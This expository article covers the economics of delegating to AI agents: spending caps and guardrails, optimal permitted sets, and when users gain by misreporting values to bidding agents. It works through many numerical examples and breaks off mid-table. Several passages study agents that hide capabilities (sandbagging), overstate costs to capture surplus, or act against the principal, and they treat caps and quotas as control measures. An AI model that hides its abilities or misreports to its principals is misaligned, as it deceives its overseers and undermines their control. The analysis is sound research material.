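# What restricting an AI agent's actions costs its principal, and when it rewards misreporting

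## Principals, agents, permitted actions and reports

People and firms now give AI agents tasks such as bidding in auctions, buying goods and running code, and someone nearly always limits what the agent may do. A limit can leave the person the agent serves worse off, and it can change whether the people and agents involved do best by telling one another the truth. Economists developed most of the tools for studying both effects before AI agents existed, in the theories of delegation and mechanism design.

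For example, a user wants an item that is worth 200 to her, and she tells her purchasing agent so. The agent bids for her in a sealed-bid first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. She has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of b wins with probability b/300 and leaves her 200 − b better off if it wins, so her average gain is (200 − b) × b/300. This is largest at b = 100, where it is 33.3. However, the company that provides the agent has capped its bids at 40, which reduces her average gain to 21.3. The auction comes from *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), which had 25 commercial language models bid in it. Dube devised the cap for the experiment and did not take it from any provider's rules.

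The user is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose welfare the calculation measures. The provider is the *limit-setter*. Bids from 0 to 40 make up the *permitted set*, which economists call the delegation set. With no cap, the agent would have *full discretion*. The cap is a *guardrail*, a rule that narrows what the agent can end up doing. The user's statement that the item is worth 200 to her is a *report*, a statement, true or false, about something only the party making it knows.

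A limit's purpose depends on who sets it. A firm that gives its own buyer a spending limit is both principal and limit-setter. It wants protection from an agent whose aims differ from its own, and it has every reason to drop a limit that costs more than it saves. The same is true of a user who decides how much access an AI agent gets to her computer, an example from Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. A provider or a regulator also has other people to consider, such as the sellers whom a malfunctioning agent might flood with bids, so its limit may leave the principal worse off by design. The principal's loss doesn't show that the limit is a mistake, but it does give the principal a motive to get around it, which a firm limiting its own buyer does not have.

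### Misreporting in two directions

Suppose the provider replaces the cap with a softer guardrail that leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and counts only 0.4 of each unit above 40. Suppose also that the agent bids half of the reported value, as 17 of Dube's 25 models did. If the user truthfully reports a value of 200, the agent offers 100 and the guardrail reduces the bid to 64. If she reports 380 instead, the agent offers 190 and the guardrail reduces the bid to 100, which is the bid she wanted, so she gains by lying to her own agent about the item's value.

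The agent also reports to the principal on what it knows, what it can do or what it has done. It may misreport its abilities by doing badly on a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues describe such an agent by the actions it can take, its payoff from each action, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. In their model, an agent can hide capabilities it has but cannot fake ones it lacks, so a weak agent cannot pass an evaluation by pretending to be strong. The user in the auction has no such limit on her report and can type any number.

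Bergemann and colleagues give two readings of an AI agent's payoffs and preferences, neither of which requires the agent to have an inner life. Preferences may literally be the rewards on which developers trained the system, or they may be shorthand for choices coherent enough to look as if the system were maximising something. The formal results require only that the choices be coherent in this way.

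How much an agent can gain by hiding its abilities depends on what the principal can verify. If a job is worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 30, a principal who knows both figures pays 30 and keeps 70. If the agent instead hides its cheaper method and claims a cost of just under 100, the principal pays nearly 100 and the agent gains nearly 70. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, prove more generally that an agent whose costs nobody can verify takes the entire surplus. If the principal can verify costs, the agent must actually incur the cost it claims, but it can still secure at least 1/e of the surplus, about 37%. Both results assume a naive principal, who believes the agent has disclosed all its abilities. Deng and Li have human cases in mind, such as a software developer who hides a streamlined workflow while the client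 is scoping a project.

The principal may also be unable to see what the agent has done. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard, and distinguish it from hidden information, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something relevant before the principal hands over the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the distinction to systems in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks to language-model agents. The supervisor has less information than those agents. Each works from a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account, and the supervisor may never see that text. Nobody can easily work out a model's decision rule from its billions of numerical parameters, and the reasoning behind an answer may stay hidden.

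### From delegated decisions to AI agents

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*, a Northwestern University discussion paper that later appeared in a 1984 volume. A principal who cannot observe the circumstances leaves the decision to a better-informed agent and chooses only which decisions the agent may make. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström traces the wider principal-agent problem to misaligned preferences and performance that is hard to measure, with pay tied to measured results as the usual remedy. Delegation theory covers cases where such pay is unavailable. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best permitted set for a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on the decision. Automated bidding drew attention to reports from the principal to the agent, because advertisers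 now describe their values or targets to software that bids for them. According to Dube, Kolumbus and Nisan showed in 2022 that users can gain by misreporting to a learning agent that bids for them, and Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth showed in 2023 that advertisers can gain by misstating their constraints to an automated bidder, under both first-price and second-price rules. In 2025, Huang and colleagues gave language models a similar role, eliciting people's preferences and acting on them, and assumed that users report honestly. Dube's paper examines that assumption, while Bergemann and colleagues study the agent's honesty.

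### Mechanisms and honest reports

A *type* is the private information of whoever makes a report. In the auction it is the user's 200; for an AI agent it may be its abilities and aims. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) gives the standard definition of a *mechanism* as the messages that each participant may send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and at what price. Participants rarely know everything that affects the outcome (the user does not know her rival's bid), so they compare *expected payoffs*. An expected payoff, such as the 33.3 above, is the sum of the payoffs of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

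If the only messages are statements of type, economists call the mechanism *direct*. Write U(r, θ) for the expected payoff of someone whose true type is θ and who reports r, while everybody else reports honestly. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if

U(θ, θ) ≥ U(r, θ) for every true type θ and every possible report r,

so that no one gains by reporting falsely. A stricter version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires the inequality to hold whatever the others report and not merely on average.

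The user and her agent form their own direct mechanism, because she reports a value and the agent converts it into a bid. Ignoring the cap, if the agent bids the full reported value, an honest user gains nothing, since she pays what the item is worth to her. Reporting 100 would earn her 33.3, so this rule is not incentive compatible. If the agent instead bids half the reported value, then U(r, 200) = (200 − r/2) × (r/2)/300, which is largest when she reports her true value, r = 200.

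### The revelation principle and the taxation principle

The agent that halves is a small instance of the *revelation principle*, which Novikov dates to papers of 1973 to 1979. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a way of playing from which no participant gains by departing alone. Under the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes with honest reporting as an equilibrium. The direct mechanism asks people for their types, works out the message each type would have sent in the original mechanism, and applies the original rule to those messages. Honesty is then optimal because a lie only sends the message of some other type, which the person could have sent before and had no reason to send.

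Novikov adds that the principle guarantees one honest equilibrium but doesn't rule out dishonest ones. It also assumes that whoever runs the mechanism follows the published rule. For decades the principle was a tool for proofs, since nobody was going to compute everyone's equilibrium message for them. Dube observes that AI agents now do something close to this, because a user describes herself and the agent works out what to bid. But the guarantee covers only an agent that sends the message the user would have chosen herself. An agent with other aims sends a different message, and so, in effect, does a loyal agent whose bid is later changed by a guardrail. Honest reporting may still be the user's best choice. Under the hard cap of 40, a report of 200 leads to a bid of 40, and no other report gets her a better result. Under the softer guardrail she can gain by lying, and the size of that gain,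 which Dube calls "within-range regret", is something to measure.

Under the *taxation principle*, any deterministic, incentive-compatible rule for one person amounts to a menu from which that person picks the best item. The menu is the set of outcomes that some report would produce, and honesty is optimal exactly when each type's honest report yields that type's favourite outcome in the set. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) gives the version for a single buyer, where each menu item is an allocation paired with a price. With several participants, each still faces a menu, but the others' reports can change it, as *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) explains for auctions. A school of control theorists in Moscow independently reached much the same result. Novikov credits Burkov and Enaleev with a 1985 theorem that honest reporting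 is a dominant strategy exactly when each participant receives the best item from a set that its own report cannot alter.

A principal could question the agent about the circumstances and act on the answers by a fixed rule, or it could give the agent a set of permitted actions and let it choose. In *Algorithmic Delegation*, Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues use the taxation principle to treat these as one problem, so that designing the rule comes down to choosing the set. The equivalence does not cover rules that involve chance, and earlier work that they cite found conditions under which such rules serve the principal better. The equivalence also assumes that an agent of any type can make any report. If an agent must pass a test before it can claim an ability, agents of different ability can face different permitted sets.

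### The cost of a limit

The cost of a limit is the best payoff someone can get from the agent without the limit, minus the payoff with it. Under the payoff formula, the hard cap of 40 in the auction costs the user the following amounts, depending on the item's value.

| Value of the item to the user | Best bid without a cap | Expected payoff at that bid | Expected payoff under the cap | Cost of the cap |
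|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 75 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| 250 | 125 | 52.1 | 28.0 | 24.1 |
| 300 | 150 | 75.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 |

Dube reports an average of 16.2, but the loss varies widely between users. The same cap barely reduces the payoff of a user who values the item at 100 and removes more than half the payoff of one who values it at 300.

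The guardrail's cost to users depends on whether they report their values honestly. The softer guardrail costs an honest user with a value of 200 about 4.3, because it results in a bid of 64 instead of 100, but it costs her nothing if she claims a value of 380. An estimate that assumes honest reports will therefore overstate both what this guardrail costs users and how much it lowers their bids.

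The cost of a restriction also depends on whose payoff one counts. When the hard cap lowers the user's bid from 100 to 40, she loses 12.0, but the seller, who collects the higher of the two bids, loses 14.0 in expected revenue. In an example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, a restriction hurts the agent but benefits the principal. A firm lets a machine operator choose among items A, B and C, priced at 1, 3 and 4. Only the operator knows which of three equally likely jobs he faces, and he cares how well the item suits the job but not about its price. Given all three items, he picks C for one job and B for the other two, and the firm's expected payoff, value minus price, is 10/3. If the firm removes B, he still picks C for the first job but picks A for the other two, where A is worth 1 less than B and costs 2 less. The operator's expected payoff falls from 20/3 to 6, a cost of 2/3, while the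 firm's rises to 4, a cost of −2/3.

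## When limiting the agent makes the principal better off

The firm that took item B away from its machine operator gained because he ignored the price. Economists usually study such conflicts in a model where the decision is a number, such as an amount to spend, and the agent always wants a somewhat higher number than the principal. Bergemann and colleagues apply this model to AI agents, where the limit represents a cap on spending, tool use or what the agent may authorise.

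Suppose a firm lets an AI agent decide how much computing capacity to rent each day. The right amount for the firm, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent sees it. Economists call θ the state. If the agent rents the amount a, the firm's payoff is −(a − θ)², so it loses the square of the error. The agent's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², which is highest when it rents θ + b, where b is its bias. With full discretion, the agent rents b too much every day, and the firm loses b².

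Now let the firm impose a cap, c, that is no lower than b. The agent rents θ + b if the cap allows it and c otherwise. In states from 0 to c − b the cap makes no difference and the firm still loses b². In states from c − b to 1 the cap binds, and the firm loses (c − θ)². Adding up over all the states gives an expected loss of

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3 = cb² + (1 − c)³/3 − (2/3)b³.

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive for caps between 1 − b and 1 + b. Above 1 + b, the cap never binds. If b is at most 1/2, the best cap is therefore 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.25, the firm's options compare as follows.

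| What the agent may rent | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Any amount (full discretion) | 0.0625 |
| Up to 1 | 0.0521 |
| Up to 0.75 (the best cap) | 0.0417 |
| Up to 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Up to 0.25 | 0.1458 |
| Nothing: the firm ignores the agent and always rents 0.5 | 0.0833 |

A cap of 1 brings half of the possible gain, even though it rules out only amounts that the firm would never want. The cap of 0.75 also rules out amounts that the firm would sometimes want, but it doesn't leave the firm worse off in any state. It binds when θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 is then at most 0.25 away from the right amount, while the agent would be off by 0.25 without the cap.

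Tighter caps hurt the firm when θ is high. Under a cap of 0.5, the firm rents half of what it needs when θ is 1, and the losses on such days exactly cancel the gains on days when θ is nearer the middle. Below a cap of about 0.41, the firm would do better ignoring the agent and renting 0.5 every day. At a cap of 0.25, the agent's information has no effect, because the agent never wants less than 0.25 and so always rents exactly that. A limit therefore helps up to a point and then does more harm than good, and no permitted set reduces the loss to zero.

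A cap also makes more agents worth using. With full discretion, an agent does better than a fixed action of 0.5 only if its bias is below about 0.289. Under the best cap, any agent with a bias below 0.5 does better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a principal willing to delegate any decision would need an agent with nearly the same values as its own. Delegating one kind of task can still benefit the principal despite a considerable difference in values, if the agent is accurate enough or has options the principal lacks.

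### Caps, gaps and shared budgets

A cap leaves the agent an unbroken interval of choices. The firm could instead ban a range in the middle, such as amounts between 0.4 and 0.5. An agent that wanted 0.43 would then rent 0.4, which helps the firm, and one that wanted 0.47 would rent 0.5, which hurts it. Since all states are equally likely, these changes cancel on average and the average bias stays the same. But the amount rented follows the state less closely, so the firm loses more.

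Much of the theory since Holmström is about when this reasoning carries over to states that are not equally likely. According to He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, Kováč and Mylovanov showed in 2009 that, for these payoffs and a constant bias, an interval is optimal as long as the distribution of states satisfies a regularity condition. Under that condition, the interval does at least as well as even rules that involve chance. The best cap is the point at which the agent's request for more gives the firm no reason to allow a higher amount. If the agent wants to rent 0.75 or more, the state must lie between 0.5 and 1, and the firm's own best guess would be 0.75. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used the interval result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade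 agreements.

Gaps in the permitted actions can help when the agent's bias varies with the state. Melumad and Shibano, and later Alonso and Matouschek, studied agents whose preferred action varies less with the state than the principal's does. Suppose an agent's preferred amount rises evenly from 0.375 when the state is 0 to 0.625 when it is 1. With full discretion, the firm's loss is 0.0469. If the firm permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent picks 0.25 in the lower half of the states and 0.75 in the upper half, and the loss falls to 0.0208. A cap would do little here because the agent stays too close to the middle.

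Kleiner's own results concern agents that make several decisions at once. Suppose the firm's agent rents capacity for two projects whose needs are independent, and has the same upward bias on both. If the firm fixes the total at 1 and lets the agent divide it, the agent can't act on its wish for more, so it divides the total exactly as the firm would. The expected loss is 0.0417 per project, whatever the bias. Separate caps do equally well when the bias is 0.25. When the bias is 0.5 or more, separate permissions are worthless, and the firm would lose 0.0833 per project by ignoring the agent. Fixing the total halves that loss, and Kleiner proves that it is the best rule for biases this large. For smaller biases, the best permitted set has a curved boundary, along which the agent can trade capacity for one project against capacity for the other at a varying rate.

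### Agents that have to search

So far, the agent has known the state without effort. An agent that needs effort to learn the state may respond to a limit by learning less. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) begins with a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0, and the minister can make an effort to learn which is right.

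Suppose the president thinks policy R is right with probability 0.8, and learning which policy is right reduces the minister's payoff by 0.3. A minister who shares her view expects 0.8 from choosing R without learning and 0.7 from learning first, so he doesn't learn, and the president expects 0.8. A minister who thinks the two policies equally promising expects only 0.5 without learning, so he learns, and the president gets 1. Restricting the first minister doesn't help the president, because banning either policy leaves him only one option and therefore no reason to learn.

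In the full model, where the agent also chooses what kind of information to gather, the best agent leans the same way as the principal but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues find that choosing such an agent is typically better for the principal than restricting the agent's choices. That conclusion depends on which choices are available. They cite Szalay, who showed in 2005 that banning a safe option can make an agent learn more. If the example also included a compromise policy worth 0.75 in either case, the undecided minister would take it, because learning would leave him with 0.7. If the president then banned the compromise, he would go back to learning, and her payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

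An agent may also search for solutions and show the principal only the one it likes best. For instance, companies that want to merge work out possible structures for the deal and propose one to the regulator. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much the principal loses compared with searching itself. In their main model, the agent examines n candidates, each an independent draw from the same distribution, and proposes one. The principal can accept or refuse it, and both sides get zero if the principal refuses. No candidate is worth less than zero to either side.

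Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the principal can always set a minimum standard that secures at least half of what it would expect from examining the same n candidates itself and taking its favourite. The standard tests only how much the principal values the proposal. To set it, the principal must know n and how its own values are distributed, but not what the agent wants.

The proof uses a result from the theory of optimal stopping. Let T be the median value of the principal's favourite among the n candidates, and suppose for simplicity that values vary continuously. With probability one half, at least one candidate is worth more than T, and the principal then receives at least T. For any given candidate, the chance that none of the others exceeds T is at least one half. If none does and the candidate itself exceeds T, the agent has nothing else acceptable to propose, so the principal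 also receives the full excess over T. The principal's expected payoff is therefore at least half of T plus half of the sum of the candidates' expected excesses. This is at least half of the favourite's expected value, which cannot be more than T plus the whole sum.

The principal can often do much better than the guarantee. Suppose there are ten candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal. The principal would get 0.909 on average by searching itself, and 0.091 from an unrestricted agent with exactly opposite tastes. The median standard, about 0.933, raises that worst-case average to at least 0.467, but half the time no candidate meets it. With a standard of 0.8, that happens only 11% of the time and the principal is guaranteed at least 0.714 on average, so a standard, like a cap, can be too strict.

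The guaranteed share rises from half to 63% if a candidate's values to the principal and the agent are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also see how much the agent values the proposal, it can demand more of proposals the agent strongly favors, and the share approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. All these guarantees assume that the agent examines n candidates, which is why Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing the agent's effort matters more than knowing its tastes.

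### When the principal does not know the bias

A minimum standard works without any knowledge of the agent's preferences, but the cap of 1 − b requires the firm to know b. Bergemann and colleagues replace the known bias with a probability distribution over biases that are never negative, which represents what a developer believes about an AI agent after training it. For a known bias, the loss changed with the cap at the rate b² − (1 − c)². For an uncertain one, the average of b² takes the place of b², and that average equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance. The best cap is therefore

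c* = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance).

The formula holds as long as no possible bias exceeds c*. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets that leads the agent to report its bias honestly.

If the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability, its mean is 0.25 and its variance 0.0225, so the best cap is about 0.71, slightly tighter than the 0.75 for a bias known to be 0.25. The uncertainty raises the firm's loss from 0.0625 to 0.085 under full discretion, but only from 0.0417 to 0.0468 under the best cap, because the cap prevents most of the loss when the bias is 0.4.

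The squared mean and the variance enter the formula only as a sum, so adding one unit to either justifies the same tightening. However, the two interact in the principal's payoff. The next table applies the loss formula of Bergemann and colleagues to three mean biases, with the best cap for each.

| Mean bias | Loss if the bias always equals the mean | Loss if it is 0.15 above or below the mean, with equal probability | Gain from removing the spread |
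|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0180 | 0.0296 | 0.0116 |
| 0.25 | 0.0417 | 0.0468 | 0.0051 |
| 0.40 | 0.0747 | 0.0699 | −0.0048 |

Predictability helps the principal most when the agent is well aligned. The principal sets a looser cap when the agent's mean bias is low, and the outcome then depends more on whether the agent uses its freedom as expected. Better alignment also helps more when the principal is surer of the bias, because giving the agent more room is then safer. With full discretion, the benefit of each improvement would not depend on the other.

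In the last row, removing the spread in bias makes the firm worse off. An agent whose bias is either 0.25 or 0.55 is fairly useful half the time, and the cap limits the harm in the other half, whereas an agent with a bias of exactly 0.4 is never much use. The row compares two training processes that produce different agents. It doesn't show that studying a badly aligned agent does harm, although Bergemann and colleagues' use of "interpretability" to mean low variance could suggest that. If the firm had the less predictable agent and learned its bias, it could cap the agent at 0.75 if the bias was 0.25 and ignore it if the bias was 0.55, and the firm's expected loss would fall from 0.0699 to 0.0625.

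Whether a developer can impose a cap also affects which training process it should choose. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, further training lowers the mean bias but makes the remaining bias harder to predict. A developer who will give the agent full discretion should stop at a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One who can impose the best cap should continue to a mean of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap prevents the worst outcomes.

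### When the agent may want the opposite

A cap protects the firm because the firm knows that the agent errs upwards. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a principal who cannot tell whether an AI agent shares the principal's aim entirely or pursues the reverse. In their example, a medical treatment helps some patients and harms others, and each patient helped counts as 1 and each patient harmed as −1. The principal knows what share of each patient group the treatment helps, but only the agent can tell from further data, such as medical images, which individuals it helps.

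Fudenberg and Liang give the principal two kinds of limit. A *quota* fixes how many patients in a group receive the treatment but lets the agent choose them. An *input restriction* limits how much the agent's data can reveal about which patients the treatment will help. For each combination of limits, they calculate the principal's payoff in the best case, with an aligned agent and data as useful as the restriction allows, and in the worst case, with a hostile agent and data that suit its purpose. Their risk-reward frontier consists of the pairs of payoffs in which neither can rise unless the other falls.

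In their main example the treatment helps four patients in nine, or 8 in a group of 18. With a quota of 8 and unrestricted data, an aligned agent treats exactly the 8 whom the treatment helps, for a payoff of 8. A hostile agent treats 8 of the 10 whom it harms, for a payoff of −8. Without a quota it would treat all 10. A quota of 4 reduces the two payoffs to 4 and −4. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, in general, with unrestricted data, each unit of best-case gain along the frontier lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. Quotas can reduce the principal's exposure to the agent, but they cannot improve this one-for-one tradeoff. A principal who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the agent at all.

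Restricting the data does improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the principal sets a quota of 3 and gives the agent only data in which every identifiable set of patients has a success rate of at least one third. In the best case, the data identify 3 patients whom the treatment is certain to help, for a payoff of 3. The treatment would also have helped 5 of the other 15, which is exactly the minimum rate of one third. In the worst case, the agent treats 3 patients, and the treatment helps 1 and harms 2, for a payoff of −1. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, these limits are worth 0.5 for the group of 18, whereas the quota of 8 with unrestricted data is worth −2.

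The best restriction withholds only one kind of data, and which kind depends on how often the treatment works. In a group where the treatment usually fails, the principal would by default treat nobody, so the agent is useful only for finding the exceptions. The principal should give the agent any data that can show the treatment will help someone, but withhold data that would show too clearly whom the treatment will harm. Where the treatment usually works, the principal would by default treat everybody and needs the agent to find the people who shouldn't be treated, so the data to withhold is whatever would show too clearly whom the treatment will help.

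Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups of patients the principal should entrust to the agent. In their example, the treatment succeeds for 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. As the principal gives more weight to the worst case, it should withdraw the agent from the oldest group first, then the middle group, then the youngest. Groups whose success rates are farthest from one half, where treating and not treating are equally good, are withdrawn first. Where the treatment usually fails, no restriction can guarantee a success rate among treated patients higher than the group's own. Among the over-75s, a hostile agent could therefore still treat nine patients whom the treatment harms for every one it helps.

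These results assume that the principal can assemble data that is exactly as informative as it wants, which may be difficult with images or clinical notes. They also don't cover the partly aligned agents of the quadratic model. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question, along with what a principal could learn about an agent by watching its decisions over time.

### When the principal cannot say which states are likely

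The cap of 0.75 was best because every state was equally likely. A firm entering a new market may have no idea how often each state will occur. He and colleagues keep the quadratic payoffs and the known bias, but assume the principal knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1 and judges each rule by the largest expected loss it could produce in any state.

If the principal must choose one permitted set and keep to it, any set that leaves the agent a real choice exposes the principal to an error of at least the bias, b, in some state. For a bias of up to 1/2, no set has a lower worst-case loss than the full range from 0 to 1, whose worst-case loss is b². For a larger bias, the best choice is to fix the action at 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. When the bias is 0.25, capping the action at 0.75 gives the same worst-case loss as the full range, 0.0625, because the largest error is 0.25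 in both cases. A firm that thinks the states may be about equally likely can therefore impose that cap without increasing its worst-case loss.

Choosing the permitted set at random lowers the principal's worst-case loss. In He and colleagues' first example, the bias is 1/2, and the principal fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose any action between 1/2 and 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and the interval does badly in low ones, so mixing them evens out the losses and reduces the worst case from 0.25 to 0.1875.

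The best random rule always permits one default action,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and never permits the actions just above it, from a₀ up to 2b − a₀. Beyond this gap the principal sometimes permits an interval, whose ends it draws at random. In state 0 the agent wants b, which is slightly more than the default, and it would move up if it could. The gap removes every action that is closer to b than the default is, so the agent stays put until the state is high enough to make a larger jump worthwhile. He and colleagues compare this with firms that keep investment at a routine level until a project passes a hurdle, after which much larger sums become available.

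The worst-case loss under this rule is a₀². For a bias of 1/2 it is about 0.166, a third less than under the best fixed set. For a bias of 0.25 it is 0.0594, only 5% less than the 0.0625 under the best fixed set. With that smaller bias, if the states did turn out to be equally likely, the firm's average loss would also be higher than under the cap of 0.75, at about 0.0568 against 0.0417. Randomising therefore helps mainly against strongly biased agents.

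He and colleagues prove that when the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have, setting the same rule for that bias remains optimal under the worst-case standard, even if the agent's bias depends on the state in an unknown way. This rule requires only an upper bound on the bias, rather than the mean and variance that Bergemann and colleagues' cap requires, but it still assumes that the agent never errs downwards.

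## Why a principal misreports to its own agent

The user of a bidding agent usually cannot choose its bids, only what to tell the agent, which turns her report into a bid. Dube assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each report, that whoever runs the auction follows the published rules, and that the other participants' agents act as they would if their own principals reported honestly, whatever this user says. The analysis allows for an agent that is incompetent or serves someone else's interests.

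Write a(r) for the action that follows report r, and u(a, θ) for the expected payoff of action a to a principal whose true type is θ. The *reachable set* consists of every action that some report produces. *Within-range regret*, W, is the amount by which the best reachable action beats the action that follows an honest report:

W(θ) = [highest u(a, θ) among reachable actions] − u(a(θ), θ).

Dube's central result is that the most a principal can gain by misreporting equals W, the difference between its payoff from the best action in the reachable set and its payoff from reporting honestly. The reachable set contains exactly the actions the agent would take in response to some report, so choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable action. The highest payoff from any report is therefore the highest payoff from any reachable action, which exceeds the honest payoff by W. Honesty is optimal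 exactly when W is zero, when the honest report already leads to the best action the principal can get from this agent.

### An honest user with a useless agent

Dube contrasts W, what the principal could gain from a different report, with *unrestricted regret*, R, what it could gain from a perfect agent. R compares the honest action with every action the mechanism accepts, including those that no report would produce. (Dube defines R as the maximum over all types, but I give it for one type at a time because that is easier to follow.) W can never exceed R, because the actions that reports can produce are only some of those the mechanism accepts.

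The following table uses the earlier example of a first-price auction, in which the user values the item at 200 and her rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300.

| How the agent bids | Bid after an honest report | Expected payoff | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reported value | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The full reported value | 200 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 50 for reports up to 100, 70 for reports up to 150, and 150 for higher reports | 150 | 25.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
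| Always 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

With the third agent, the user does best to claim a value between 100 and 150, which gets her a bid of 70. That recovers 5.3 of the 8.3 she loses by being honest. She can't recover the other 3.0, because no report gets her a bid of 100.

The last agent ignores its user entirely, so she has no reason to lie to it, but it never wins her anything. A W of zero is therefore not evidence that an agent is good. A low R, however, does guarantee a low W. Dube shows that if R is at most ε for every agent, no principal can gain more than ε by misreporting while the others are honest. When ε is zero, this is the revelation principle.

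Dube generated 60,000 random games with random reachable sets to see how often the two measures differ. W was below R in 58% of them and zero in 20%. W averaged 1.17 and R averaged 1.64, so R overstated the gain from lying by about 40% on average. The percentages depend on how Dube generated the games and aren't estimates of how often the two measures differ in real markets.

### First-price and second-price auctions

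The agent in the second row, which bids whatever value the user reports, is the simplest one a provider could build. In a first-price auction, a user gains nothing from this agent if she reports her true value, but she earns 33.3 if she reports 100.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other bid instead of its own. If the agent bids b and the rival bids c, the user gains 200 − c whenever c is below b. Averaged over the rival's possible bids, her payoff is

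(200b − b²/2)/300,

which is highest at b = 200, where it is 66.7. If she reports 100, she misses auctions that she could have won for less than 200, and her payoff falls to 50. If she reports 300, she also wins auctions that cost her more than 200, and her payoff again falls to 50. Honesty is now optimal and W is zero.

Whether a user gains by lying to her agent depends on how well the agent's bidding rule suits the auction, so a second-price auction doesn't by itself make users honest. Suppose the agent bids half the reported value. In a second-price auction, a user who honestly reports her value of 200 gets a bid of 100 and a payoff of 50. If she claims a value of 400, the agent bids 200 and her payoff rises by 16.7 to 66.7. With the same agent in a first-price auction, she has no reason to lie.

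### Agents that learn from experience

Many bidding agents adjust their bids as they see what works, rather than following a fixed formula. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each have an agent of this kind. Each user states a value to their agent once. The agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions, and neither bids above the value it was given. The paper's main algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts by bidding at random and gradually favours the bids that would have earned the most in past auctions.

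In one simulation of a second-price auction, two users reported values of 1 and 0.5 to their agents. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the second agent lost no matter what it bid, so it had nothing more to learn, and its bids stayed scattered between 0 and 0.5. Since the winner pays the loser's bid, the first user paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 she would have paid if both agents had bid the reported values.

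This gives some users a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and her rival has reported 0.5. If she reports honestly, she almost always loses. If she reports 1, her agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time on average.

In a first-price auction, users with the same kind of agent do best by reporting honestly. The agent with the higher reported value learns to bid just enough to win, which is about the other user's reported value. The user with a value of 0.4 could win by reporting 1, but she would pay about 0.5. In effect, the two users face the textbook second-price auction, in which nobody gains by lying. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of learning algorithms, called mean-based, which rarely choose actions that have done badly so far. The proof assumes that the pattern of bids eventually settles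 down, as it did in their simulations.

Dube treats this reversal as a special case of the identity, but it is one only if the user's "action" is her agent's whole course of learning and the payoff includes the rival's response. When both users in the second-price example are honest, the rival's agent ends up bidding between 0.4 and 0.5. Against those bids, no bid would earn anything for a user with a value of 0.4, so her W in any single auction is zero. She still gains by reporting 1, because her agent's higher bids change what the rival's agent learns.

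*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), a second paper by the same pair, has an example in which the rival's response is easy to isolate. Two firms use learning agents to decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's unit cost is 1/2. Each firm tells its agent its unit cost. The second row of the table is a hypothetical case in which the rival's agent doesn't respond.

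| Reports | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms report 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.0278 |
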